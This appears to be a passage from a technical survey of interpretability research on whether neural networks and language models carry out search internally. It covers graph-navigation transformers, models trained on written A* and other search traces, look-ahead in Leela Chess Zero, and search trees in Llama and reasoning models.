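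### Three kinds of mismatch

Some networks that match no textbook algorithm exactly still run a parallel or approximate form of one. Path merging resembles reachability doubling with some of the merges left incomplete, and the Sokoban network resembles bidirectional search run separately for each box. The textbook name is still useful in such cases if the description also gives the differences, because readers can use the name to estimate how the work grows with path length.

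Other networks mix an algorithm with a rule of thumb. When its chains are too short, the tree-climbing transformer of Brinkmann and colleagues also favors nodes that aren't dead ends. The transformers of Ye and colleagues, which combine following paths with counting edges, failed on pairs of chains and on pairs of separate ten-node groups in which every node is joined to all the others in its group. Following edges would solve the paired groups in one step, but counting edges would wrongly connect them because every node has nine edges. The failure on these groups therefore shows that the transformers were relying on edge counts.

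In the third kind of procedure, the network scores the possible next nodes, moves to the best one and repeats from there, without keeping a frontier or a set of routes. The networks of Khona and colleagues and those in *ALPINE* work this way. The procedure resembles the last step of value iteration, but the network has stored the equivalent of the values in advance.

SLN is harder to classify because its map has to be computed afresh for each graph. It may even be an approximate form of repeated squaring. Repeatedly multiplying a graph's table of edges by itself makes the table's leading eigenvectors dominate the result, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues use to explain why their maps reflect long distances. A network that carried out a few such multiplications could end up with activations that correlate with a spectral embedding without ever computing eigenvectors. Cohen and colleagues compared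 only the resulting activations with a spectral embedding, so their comparison can't distinguish this process from one that does compute eigenvectors.

### Testing for properties

Where no name fits, researchers can still test what the procedure does. Four properties cover much of what people usually mean by search, and each can be tested without a complete algorithm to compare with:

- **It holds alternatives.** At least two unfinished routes are present in the activations at once, and deleting the favoured one makes the network take the other.
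- **It evaluates them.** Changing where a route leads, without changing its first few steps, changes the network's preference.
- **It revises.** If a route turns out to be blocked after the network has begun to favour it, the network drops it before making the move.
- **It uses extra steps.** More computation before a move helps, and helps most on problems that need a longer search.

| Property | Sokoban DRC network | Two-layer network of Cohen and colleagues | One-layer networks in *ALPINE* |
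|---|---|---|---|
| Holds alternatives | Yes, two routes for one box | Compares possible next edges; no routes found | Compares possible next nodes; no routes found |
| Evaluates them | Drops failing routes; no score for whole plans found | Probably by distance to the target | By stored connections to the target |
| Revises | Yes | Not tested | Nothing found that would do so |
| Uses extra steps | Yes | Two layers for every move | One layer for every move |

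Adding the properties up into a score would be misleading, because textbook breadth-first search never revises its frontier or evaluates one branch as better than another, yet it is clearly a search. The profile is useful because it helps predict how a network will behave. A network that holds a second route can recover when the first is blocked, while one that only ranks its next moves may walk back and forth between E and F.

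### Is greedy navigation a search?

There is a reasonable case for calling the network of Cohen and colleagues a planner. It considers several options, scores each by its distance from a goal and takes the best, which is close to how Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer. Engineers use similar language for systems they deliberately build this way. *Compact Bellman-Grounded Cognitive Maps for Cost-Aware Navigation* (2026) uses "planner" for a program that learns a map of one environment and then repeatedly picks the neighbour that the map ranks highest for the goal. The network of Cohen and colleagues also handles graphs it has never seen, so it must have computed any information it has about distant edges from the input, which is a further reason to call it a planner.

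The objection is that almost any network would qualify as performing search. Every language model scores all possible next words and usually picks one with a high score. If choosing the best of several immediate options counted as search, the term would no longer distinguish a network that looks ahead from one that has learned which choices are usually good. A greedy navigator evaluates what lies beyond its next move only through a single number, and if that number is wrong, it has no alternative route to use.

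The difference matters in practice over long distances. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) studies agents that steer greedily by distance in a learned representation. In one maze, a measure of how reliably this distance pointed the right way fell from 0.59 at six moves from the goal to 0.51 at ten. Because greedy navigation was not enough, the designers connected stored states into a graph, ran Dijkstra's algorithm on it, and had the agent steer towards a point six moves ahead on the resulting path.

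It seems best to reserve "search" for procedures that examine states beyond the next move while solving the problem at hand. By that standard, the *ALPINE* networks don't search, because they retrieve stored answers, and neither do those of Khona and colleagues, which navigate by a stored map. Whether the network of Cohen and colleagues searches depends on how its first layer produces the map, which is not yet known. If the layer combines information along chains of edges, the network searches there, before making any move. If it estimates positions from local features, such as how many edges each node has, the network may not search at all.

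## Models trained on written search traces

Some researchers avoid having to identify an unknown procedure by giving a model a known search algorithm to copy. They run a textbook algorithm on many problems, log its steps as text and train a transformer to continue such logs. The model can then write its own search trace for a new problem, followed by its answer. Every line of the trace has a fixed meaning, so a program can check it against the algorithm's rules.

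On the example graph (S → A → B → C → G, with the dead end S → D → E → F), a trace of A* could look like this, with one row for each state the search expands:

```
create S c0 c4
close S c0 c4    create A c1 c3    create D c1 c5
close A c1 c3    create B c2 c2
close B c2 c2    create C c3 c1
close C c3 c1    create G c4 c0
close G c4 c0
plan S    plan A    plan B    plan C    plan G
```

"Create" adds a state to the frontier, and "close" removes a state and expands it. The first number is the cost so far and the second is the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost, so their sum is f. D has an f of 6 and stays on the frontier until the search ends.

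A model trained on written search traces can get by with much less computation in its activations than a network that answers in a single pass, because the text stores the frontier and the costs. The model only has to look them up and work out the next line.

Studies of models trained on written search traces can support three separate claims. The first is that the trace follows the algorithm. The second is that the answer depends on the trace, so a different trace would have led to a different plan. The third is that the activations compute the algorithm's variables, such as which state on the frontier has the lowest f. A model could find the path by other means and then write a flawless trace, in which case only the first claim would hold.

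### Copying A*

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained transformers on A* traces from mazes and small Sokoban puzzles. In one set of experiments, their A* program broke ties in a fixed way, so each maze had only one correct trace. For more than 90% of new mazes, the models reproduced this trace and the plan exactly, over thousands of tokens. This is strong evidence that the generated text follows A*, because the match includes the order in which A* closes states.

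Training on traces also helped the models find good plans, especially when training examples were scarce. In Sokoban, a network with 45 million parameters found an optimal plan for 86.8% of new puzzles when trained on solutions alone, and for 90.8% when trained on traces. A network with 757 million parameters, trained on solutions alone, reached 92.2%.

Lehnert and colleagues then trained the smaller network to write shorter search traces. It had learned from a version of A* that breaks ties at random, so it could write different traces for the same puzzle. They sampled 32 traces per training puzzle and kept the shortest if it ended in an optimal plan and was shorter than the original. After three rounds of this, the resulting model, Searchformer, found optimal plans for 93.7% of the test puzzles. On these, its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*.

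A shorter trace shows that the model has departed from A* if it omits steps that A* must take. Before A* closes the goal, it must close every state on the frontier whose f is below the cost of the cheapest path. The misleading heuristic from earlier gives D, E and F an f of 3, so A* must explore the whole dead end, and its trace has 16 create and close steps. A model that skipped the dead end would write only 11 steps, which A* with this heuristic cannot do. The model would be either leaving out steps or choosing states by something better than the costs it writes down.

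When several states have the same f, however, A* may close them in any order, and some orders reach the goal sooner. By keeping the shortest of many traces, Lehnert and colleagues may partly have taught the model to break ties well, which would still count as A*. We can't tell from the average length whether the model breaks ties better or skips steps. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that Searchformer "no longer imitates" A* and has found a new way to plan. That is probably right, since later work from the same group describes its traces as sketches of the search, but a line-by-line check would have settled it.

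### Mixing several strategies

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 500,000 traces from twelve versions of breadth-first and depth-first search, guided by two simple heuristics. The traces record attempts to solve problems from Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 74, 24, 36 and 44 make 18, because 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. Only 57% of the traces reached the target. According to *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), the heuristics kept the traces short enough for the model to read but made more of the searches fail.

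A model trained on these traces, including the failed ones, solved 51.3% of new problems. A model of the same size solved 25.7% after training on a correct, direct solution to every problem.

The traces recorded states, operations and returns to earlier states, but not the heuristic scores, so the model had to select the next state without a written reason. To identify its strategy, Gandhi and colleagues measured the overlap between the states it visited and those visited by each of the twelve programs. The overlap ranged from 0.27 with one form of breadth-first search to 0.57 with one form of depth-first search, so no single program describes the model well.

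Further training that rewarded correct answers raised accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points. The improved models also solved about 36% of a set of training problems on which the original trace had failed, but this doesn't require a new strategy, since one of the other eleven programs might have solved the same problem. They also solved about 4% of the problems that none of the twelve programs could solve. This is better evidence of a new strategy, although a mixture of the old ones might be enough.

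### Same scores, different choices

A model can also perform as well as its teacher while making different choices. Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers in the Dark*, tested this on trees the model can't see in advance. When the model visits a state, it is given the state's children and a noisy estimate of the state's value, then picks an unvisited state to visit next.

The researchers used two families of search strategy as teachers. Leaf-based strategies choose directly from the whole frontier. Path-based strategies, which include a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, start at the root and choose a branch at each level until they reach an unvisited state. Suppose S has two children, A and D, and the search has visited S and A but not D or any of A's three children. A uniform choice from the frontier picks D with probability 1/4, while a uniform walk from S picks it with probability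 1/2.

Kim and colleagues proved that a transformer can exactly carry out the leaf-based strategies with 3 layers and the path-based ones with 12. Ma and Sojoudi, and also Yang and colleagues, proved that training finds suitable weights for forms of depth-first search, but Kim and colleagues proved only that such weights exist for their strategies. In their experiments, 8-layer transformers trained on 14,000 traces scored similarly to their teachers on measures such as how often and how quickly they found the best goal.

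The researchers then gave the teacher and the model the same history and compared the probabilities each assigned to the next state. The probabilities were close for leaf-based strategies but much further apart for path-based ones. One likely reason is that the training traces included the chosen state but not the walk that led to it, so the model had to work out the entire walk in one step. Saparov and colleagues likewise found that their transformers struggled to learn some steps of a written depth-first search on large graphs.

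This comparison tests imitation more strictly than success rates do. Researchers could apply it to any model in this section, although it covers only what the model writes.

### Correct plans after invalid traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, checked whether each step of a written A* search is legal. Their program replays the trace with its own frontier and closed set. It rejects the trace if it meets

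- a malformed line,
- a wall,
- a new square that isn't next to the one just closed,
- a "close" for a square that is not on the frontier or is already closed,
- a search that ends without closing the goal, or
- a plan that differs from the one the trace leads to.

None of these rules requires the model to close the state with the lowest f. On the example graph, a trace that explored D, E and F before A would pass regardless of its costs, and so would a breadth-first search. A valid trace therefore shows an orderly graph search, but not necessarily A*. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026) goes further and trains on texts that omit the order in which A* takes items off the frontier.

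Valmeekam and colleagues trained transformers with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 squares. One model, trained on mazes without loops, solved 79.9% of new mazes of that kind, and 97.7% of its correct plans followed a valid trace. Another, trained on grids with randomly placed walls, solved 56.2%, and 81.1% of its correct plans followed a valid trace. The link between correct plans and valid traces weakened on harder problems. In a separate experiment, a model trained on traces of up to 3,500 tokens solved only 16.2% of mazes that took A* 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and just over half of these correct plans followed a valid trace.

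Reinforcement learning also weakened the link between correct plans and valid traces. It raised the random-wall model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct plans with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Lehnert and colleagues' original models also often wrote correct plans after invalid traces.

These figures show that the trace often departs from the algorithm, but they are weaker evidence about whether the answer depends on the trace. The check is all or nothing, so one malformed line invalidates a long trace even if the rest is a sound search. Malformed text was the most common fault. The loop-free model provides better evidence. In roughly 8% of its responses, every step was legal but the plan was not the one the steps led to, so the model did not simply take its plan from the trace.

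### Does the answer need the trace?

Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Dualformer*, trained a model that can answer with or without a trace. During training, they randomly shortened the A* traces to one of four degrees:

1. Remove every "close" line.
2. Remove the costs as well. On the example graph, this leaves "create" lines for S, A, D, B, C and G. A depth-first search that tries A first would leave the same list.
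3. Also remove a random 30% of the remaining lines.
4. Remove the entire trace.

The researchers tested Dualformer on 30-by-30 mazes and counted a maze as solved if at least one of 64 attempts gave an optimal path. When it wrote out a trace, Dualformer solved 97.6% of the mazes and a model trained on complete traces solved 93.3%. Dualformer's traces also had 45.5% fewer steps than that model's. When the researchers made it skip the trace, Dualformer solved 80%, compared with 30% for a model trained only on solutions.

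For most of these mazes, then, Dualformer can find an optimal path without writing out a search. Part of the benefit of traces must come from training on them, because Dualformer did far better than the solutions-only model even when neither wrote a trace.

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on mismatched traces, pairing each maze and its correct plan with the trace of an unrelated maze. As expected, these models never wrote a valid trace. The table gives the percentage of new mazes solved, including results for Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model that the researchers trained further on 50,000 loop-free mazes.

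| Model and training mazes | Test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, loop-free | Same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| From scratch, loop-free | Long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| From scratch, random walls | Same kind | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| From scratch, random walls | Caves | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, loop-free | Same kind | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
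| Qwen3-8B, loop-free | Long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, loop-free | Caves | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

In the models trained from scratch, swapped traces worked about as well as correct ones or much better. A swapped trace describes a different maze, so the model can't read the route from it and has to find the route in its activations while writing either the trace or the plan. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy dipped, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces! (2025)* takes this as a sign that models benefit more from a consistent pattern in the training text than from the text's meaning.

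The results for Qwen3-8B suggest the opposite, although Valmeekam and colleagues call them largely consistent with the rest. Swapped traces were no better than solutions alone on any of these mazes, while correct traces raised accuracy on long corridors from 78.2% to 99.3%. The model may have seen mazes during pretraining, which would explain why solutions alone worked so well.

The swapped-trace experiment also can't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores what it writes. The model in the experiment learned from useless traces, so it had to work without relying on them.

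### Problems that need the written steps

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by some of the same researchers, found a task in which the content of the trace clearly matters. The study used artificial school arithmetic problems in which each quantity depends on others. A model trained on swapped traces still solved nearly all problems of up to four operations. At 15 operations, the most it had seen in training, it solved only 19.9%, compared with 24.7% for a model trained without traces and 98.8% for one trained on correct traces. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

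Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differ in how many sequential steps they require. Their harder problems need a longer chain of calculations, while the unfamiliar mazes have a different layout on a grid of the same size. This fits the theory on depth, since a transformer can cover a long path in a few layers by joining pieces of it. When the calculation no longer fits into one pass, the model has to write down and use intermediate results.

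Correct answers still often followed invalid traces in this study. On problems with 23 operations, well beyond the training range, this was true of 31.6% of the correct answers of the model trained on correct traces. But many of these traces would still lead a reader to the right answer. Of the 750 invalid traces, 377 used the wrong quantity in some step. In 234 of those the mistake left the value unchanged, and in another 119 a later multiplication by zero erased the error. The answer may well depend on the text in such cases, even though the text breaks the rules. (Another 352 traces could not be parsed at all.)

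Editing a trace while the model is writing it would test this dependence more directly. On the example graph, a researcher could change the estimate at D from c5 to c1 just before the model chooses which state to close after S. This would lower D's f to 2, so A* would close D next. If the model still closed A, it would not be using the written costs as A* does.

### Looking for the search in the activations

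The experiments so far concern what models write, while *ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) compares written traces with activations. Its model is a four-layer transformer with 3 million parameters, trained on traces from a modified A* search on a six-number version of Countdown. The traces record each calculation and mark each return to an earlier state, but leave out A*'s scores. The model's final answer was correct for 71% of new problems.

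The researchers trained linear probes to predict, at each stage of a trace, whether the target was still reachable without going back and whether the final answer would be correct. The probes could predict both. Those for the final answer did better than chance early in the trace, and by the end they ranked a successful trace above a failed one about 94% of the time.

Steering with these directions did not make the model search better. Nwadike and colleagues tried directions from the probes, differences between average activations, and vectors trained to make correct answers more likely. In one comparison on 256 problems, a trained vector corrected five wrong answers and made three correct ones wrong, while steering with probe directions in all 22 attention heads corrected three and made seven wrong. Intervening at more points changed more answers, and most of the changes were for the worse.

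The model may still use the information despite this failure. Raising its estimate of how promising the current state is wouldn't determine which calculation to try next, and might keep it on a bad branch for longer. A more specific test would push the activations towards "unreachable" on a good branch and count how often the model then backtracks.

The probes also don't test whether the activations compute the variables of A*, and Nwadike and colleagues say they do not assume that the model implements it. A* compares the f of each state on the frontier, using only an estimate of the remaining cost, without knowledge of whether the target is reachable from that state. f would be a good variable to look for because ChainSearch traces leave out the scores, so a probe couldn't simply recover it from numbers the model had just written. Researchers could then use an interchange intervention to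 replace the f of one abandoned state with that of another and check whether the model returns to the state that A* would choose.

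## Tests on chess networks and pretrained language models

When researchers train a network on random graphs, they can limit the shortcuts in the data and calculate exactly what each reference algorithm would store. They lose both advantages when they study a network others trained for another purpose. A chess network has learned from games in which familiar patterns, general principles and calculation all help, so it may use different strategies in different positions. A language model's training data includes many solved problems and descriptions of the algorithms.

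Researchers often have no exact search state to compare with a network's internals. In a given maze, breadth-first search has only one possible frontier after three rounds, but the statistics that tree search stores for a chess position depend on its evaluation method, selection rule and number of iterations. Most studies therefore look for parts of a search, such as a representation of a later move, rather than a complete algorithm.

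### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies its policy network without the tree search. This network gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. Look-ahead here means considering one's own later moves, not the measure of difficulty that Saparov and colleagues call lookahead. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate hidden state for each of the 64 squares. It was trained to predict the moves that tree search prefers, so its output resembles the result of a tree search regardless of how the network computes it.

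The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that have one winning first move and a known best continuation. They discarded those that a smaller Leela network could solve, because these might not need look-ahead, and those that the main network got wrong. This left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. (A "move" here is one player's turn, so the rook makes the third move.)

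For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly, for example by adding or removing one piece, in a way that greatly changed the main network's answer but hardly changed the smaller network's. They then patched activations from the altered board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. In the middle layers, the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the landing square of the first move also mattered, as expected. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55.

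Two kinds of attention head seem to process this information. One head in layer 12 carries it from the landing square of the third move to that of the first, or from h4 to g6 in the example. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight that links these two landing squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing all the others. Another 78 of the network's 360 heads attend along the paths of a knight, a bishop or a rook. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece that makes the third move from attending to that move's landing square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with longer continuations, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to compute what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

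A probe given the square where the first move lands predicted where the third move lands with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network had random weights.

These results agree well, but they don't show that the network works through the moves in order. A network that had learned a pattern, such as sacrificing a knight on g6 when a rook can reach h4, would also need information from h4. The choice of altered boards makes it unlikely that the smaller network has learned the pattern, but the larger one may have learned more patterns. The post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* also disputes the interpretation and calls the term "look-ahead" fuzzy.

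The selection of puzzles also limits the result. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the selected puzzles where the reply lands on a different square. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network uses look-ahead in every position.

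### Longer continuations and abandoned solutions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes could detect the seventh move, but with low accuracy, and patching its landing square had some effect. Seven moves may therefore be close to the network's limit.

Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The head in layer 12 mattered when the opponent captured on the square where the player had just moved, and mattered much less when all three moves landed on different squares. It also mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate, whereas a neighbouring head mattered more in the others. A textbook search would expand all these positions in the same way. The network seems to have several specialised mechanisms, although each can apply at different points in a continuation. For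 example, the head in layer 12 responds to the same pattern of captures whether it occurs in moves one to three or three to five. Cruz leaves open whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

The correct move can rank first at an intermediate layer of the network but not in the final output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, removed the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and recorded which move the network then ranked first. They collected 8,648 puzzles with this pattern. The third move's landing square was still unusually important in these puzzles, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

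The late layers seem to favour safe moves. Of the abandoned solutions, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations at layer 13 in a direction that gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the abandoned puzzles. This supports their explanation. However, in a general collection of puzzles, the network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so the shift did more than stop the late layers from overriding solutions.

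This makes it harder to predict a network's behaviour from a partial match. Even if researchers correctly identify a search inside the network, another part may override the search's result.

### One line of play or a tree?

A tree search examines several continuations, evaluates the positions they lead to and passes the results back to the first move. Jenner and colleagues studied only the best continuation and did not test whether the network compares it with others.

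Cruz did this with 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the landing square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line, so the third moves of both lines affect the choice. But the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so lowering one move's probability raises the other's. The network may score each line separately, without comparing them before the output.

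In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found such a separation in BT4, a newer Leela network. They trained simpler replacements for the network's layers, with units that are easier to interpret, and identified the 100 units that most influenced each of the two leading moves. On average, only 7% of the units in the two sets combined were in both. In positions where the network was confident, removing a unit changed later units for the same move by 67.1% on average, and those for the rival move by 1.8%.

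A tree search would have separate branches, but the network's architecture also encourages them, because the final score for a move depends only on the hidden states of the squares where the move starts and ends. A collection of rules that judged each move separately could produce the same result.

The role of the opponent is a clearer difference. In minimax, the usual tree search for two players, a move is only as good as the position after the opponent's best reply. Probes can read the opponent's moves from the Leela network, but neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz found much effect from patching the square where a reply lands. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be too obvious, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse. The second explanation is convincing, since taking a good reply away from the opponent can only help the other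 player. A better test would add a strong reply and check whether the network becomes less likely to choose the first move.

Lin and colleagues did something similar in one position, where White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. They made the network represent h7 as defended by an enemy rook, and the probability of the capture fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. The network's choice of move therefore depends partly on whether the opponent can defend the square, although checking this takes only one step. Even before the intervention, the network gave another move a higher probability (35.8%), whereas a search that examined every legal move and recognised checkmate would have played the capture.

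| Part of a tree search | Closest evidence in Leela networks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Several continuations | Third moves of two lines affect the choice | A decoded tree with more than two lines |
| The opponent's replies | Probes can read them; a defended square lowers support for a capture | A test with a strong reply later in a line |
| Evaluation of later positions | Heads read what a piece could do after the third move | A score for the end of each line |
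| Passing results back | One head carries information from the third move to the first | The content of that information |
| Revisiting promising moves | None found | Any sign of visit counts |

The evidence best fits look-ahead along a few lines in parallel, with patterns and preferences also affecting the choice. It does not fit Monte Carlo tree search, even though such a search produced the training targets. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the abandoned puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The network had learned to imitate the search's choices in ordinary games, but what it learned does not reproduce them in these positions.

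### Looking for search in Llama

In *Position: We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained language model, with breadth-first and depth-first search. They told the model which rooms of a hotel connect and asked whether someone could get from the lobby to a given room.

```
lobby → O → W, Q
lobby → G → V, M
```

The model had to answer yes or no without writing any steps. The researchers assumed that each of its 32 layers might carry out one step of the search. In each layer, they found the two room names whose activations were most similar and took this pair as the edge the model was examining. They then compared the sequence of 32 pairs with every order in which breadth-first or depth-first search could explore the tree. They counted steps as matches if they appeared in the right order, even if other layers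 came between them. On average, only 18% of the steps matched breadth-first search and 24% matched depth-first search.

The attention patterns showed a more gradual process. The final position of the input attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path in 14 layers and to rooms on the wrong path in three. Its attention to the goal peaked in layers 13 and 14, and its focus shifted to the correct answer around layer 19. The similarities between rooms changed smoothly from layer to layer, with no sign of separate steps. Eberle and colleagues conclude that the model probably relies on what they call a policy-dependent algorithm, which gradually directs attention to the correct path, rather than on exhaustive search. *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?*, a conference abstract on the same experiment, adds that the results don't suggest the model uses an accurate map of the rooms.

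The mismatch is evidence against only one way of implementing the two algorithms. The method extracts a single pair of rooms from each layer. A transformer running breadth-first search could reach O and G in one layer and all four remaining rooms in the next, then use the other 30 layers for something else. Such a network would score badly on a test designed for one edge per layer.

The researchers also did not test backward chaining, which would go from W to O and then to the lobby. The shift of attention towards the correct path would fit this algorithm too. The questions may not have required any search. The goal is reachable in all four versions of the yes-or-no question that the paper lists, so a model that always answered "yes" would be right.

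Eberle and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama and again found no close match. This makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to one model size, but testing a larger model can't correct a weakness in the method. A more useful check would be to apply the same extraction to the transformer of Brinkmann and colleagues, which is known to climb trees from the goal, and see whether it recovers the climb. It might well fail, because that network stores its chain at the last position of the input, while the extraction compares the positions of the room names with each other. In that case, the null result for Llama would be weak evidence about whether the model searches. Recovering the climb would make the null result much stronger evidence, especially on problems that the model can solve only by following several edges.

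Several of the same researchers later looked for individual steps instead of whole algorithms. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) grouped the activations of the language model Phi-4 into 50 clusters as it wrote out solutions to problems, including graph navigation. They labelled each cluster by what the model was writing at the time, such as looking for the nearest neighbour. When they turned clusters into vectors and added these to the activations, the corresponding operations became more common in the text. This method avoids guessing the complete algorithm in advance. But breadth-first and depth-first search share most of their individual steps, so researchers would also have to find out how the model decides which state to expand next.

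### Path-finding without written steps

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used a task that is harder to solve with shortcuts. The model is given a star graph with branches of equal length and must name the first node of the branch that ends at the goal. They trained each model on branches of only one length, so it couldn't learn short problems first and build on them.

A small transformer with eight layers learned to solve problems of up to three steps. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. GPT-5.4, which the researchers couldn't fine-tune, reached seven steps with a few examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off. These figures are generous, because a model was credited with a number of steps if it did reliably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

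When a fine-tuned model failed on longer branches than it had trained on, it usually named a later node on the correct branch instead of the first. On the example graph (S → A → B → C → G, with the dead end S → D → E → F), this would mean answering B instead of A. Backward chaining would produce this mistake if it ran out of layers before it got back to the start. A forward search that ran out of layers would more likely guess between A and D. But backward path merging could also stop at B, so the errors are stronger evidence for a backward direction than for a particular algorithm.

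The only internal evidence comes from the small transformer. When it solved problems with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the path from the goal to the start, roughly in backward order through the layers. Xu and colleagues report no interventions on this path.

The five-step limit applies to what models discover when all training problems are equally deep. Models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step ones, and Huang and colleagues used a curriculum to train a much smaller Qwen model to a lookahead of 256. A pretrained model may therefore fail on long paths because it never learned the algorithm in training, even though its layers could run it.

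### Planned words

Language models sometimes choose a later word before they write the words leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) reported this for rhymes in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if an internal representation both causes it to produce a particular later word and shapes the text before that word. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". Hanna and Ameisen found such representations in Qwen-3 models, and the ability to plan increased with model size. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

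*Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes information that a probe can detect about a future word from information that changes the output when researchers patch it.

A planned word resembles the goal in backward chaining, because the model chooses earlier words to fit it. But a goal is only an input to a search, and choosing "an" because "accountant" comes next requires only one step back. To match even a simple search algorithm, the model would have to represent several possible endings, work out which ones the sentence can reach and discard the rest.

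### Search trees that models write but hardly use

Reasoning models write long texts before they answer, and in a game these texts often contain a search tree. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models playing four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board. Unlike the models trained on written search traces, these had not learned to copy a specified algorithm. The paper used GPT-5 to list every move and reply considered in 9,696 of their texts.

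The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 moves. Earlier research put human players' search depth at four to six moves, but it inferred this from their choices, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Models that considered more first moves won more games, but greater depth made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for the number of first moves considered.

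Chen and colleagues tested whether the models use their trees as minimax would by comparing two ways of predicting the final move. Both scored positions with the same simple formula, based on features such as three pieces in a row. The full-tree version scored the positions at the ends of the written lines and passed the values back by minimax. The myopic version scored only the position right after each first move.

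Suppose a model writes that move X makes three in a row but that the opponent can then win, while move Y makes only two in a row and is safe. The full-tree version predicts Y and the myopic version predicts X. The myopic version predicted the moves better for every model tested. It was the only version to predict the move correctly on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 for the full-tree version.

This is evidence against minimax, but the comparison depends on the scoring formula. If a model judged the deeper positions by features the formula leaves out, the full-tree version could fail even though the model had used its whole tree. Chen and colleagues therefore also deleted selected paragraphs from the texts and found that the choice of move depended mainly on the shallow parts of the tree. The 512 turns on which only the full-tree version was right suggest that deeper analysis may still matter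 in some positions, such as when the opponent threatens to win.
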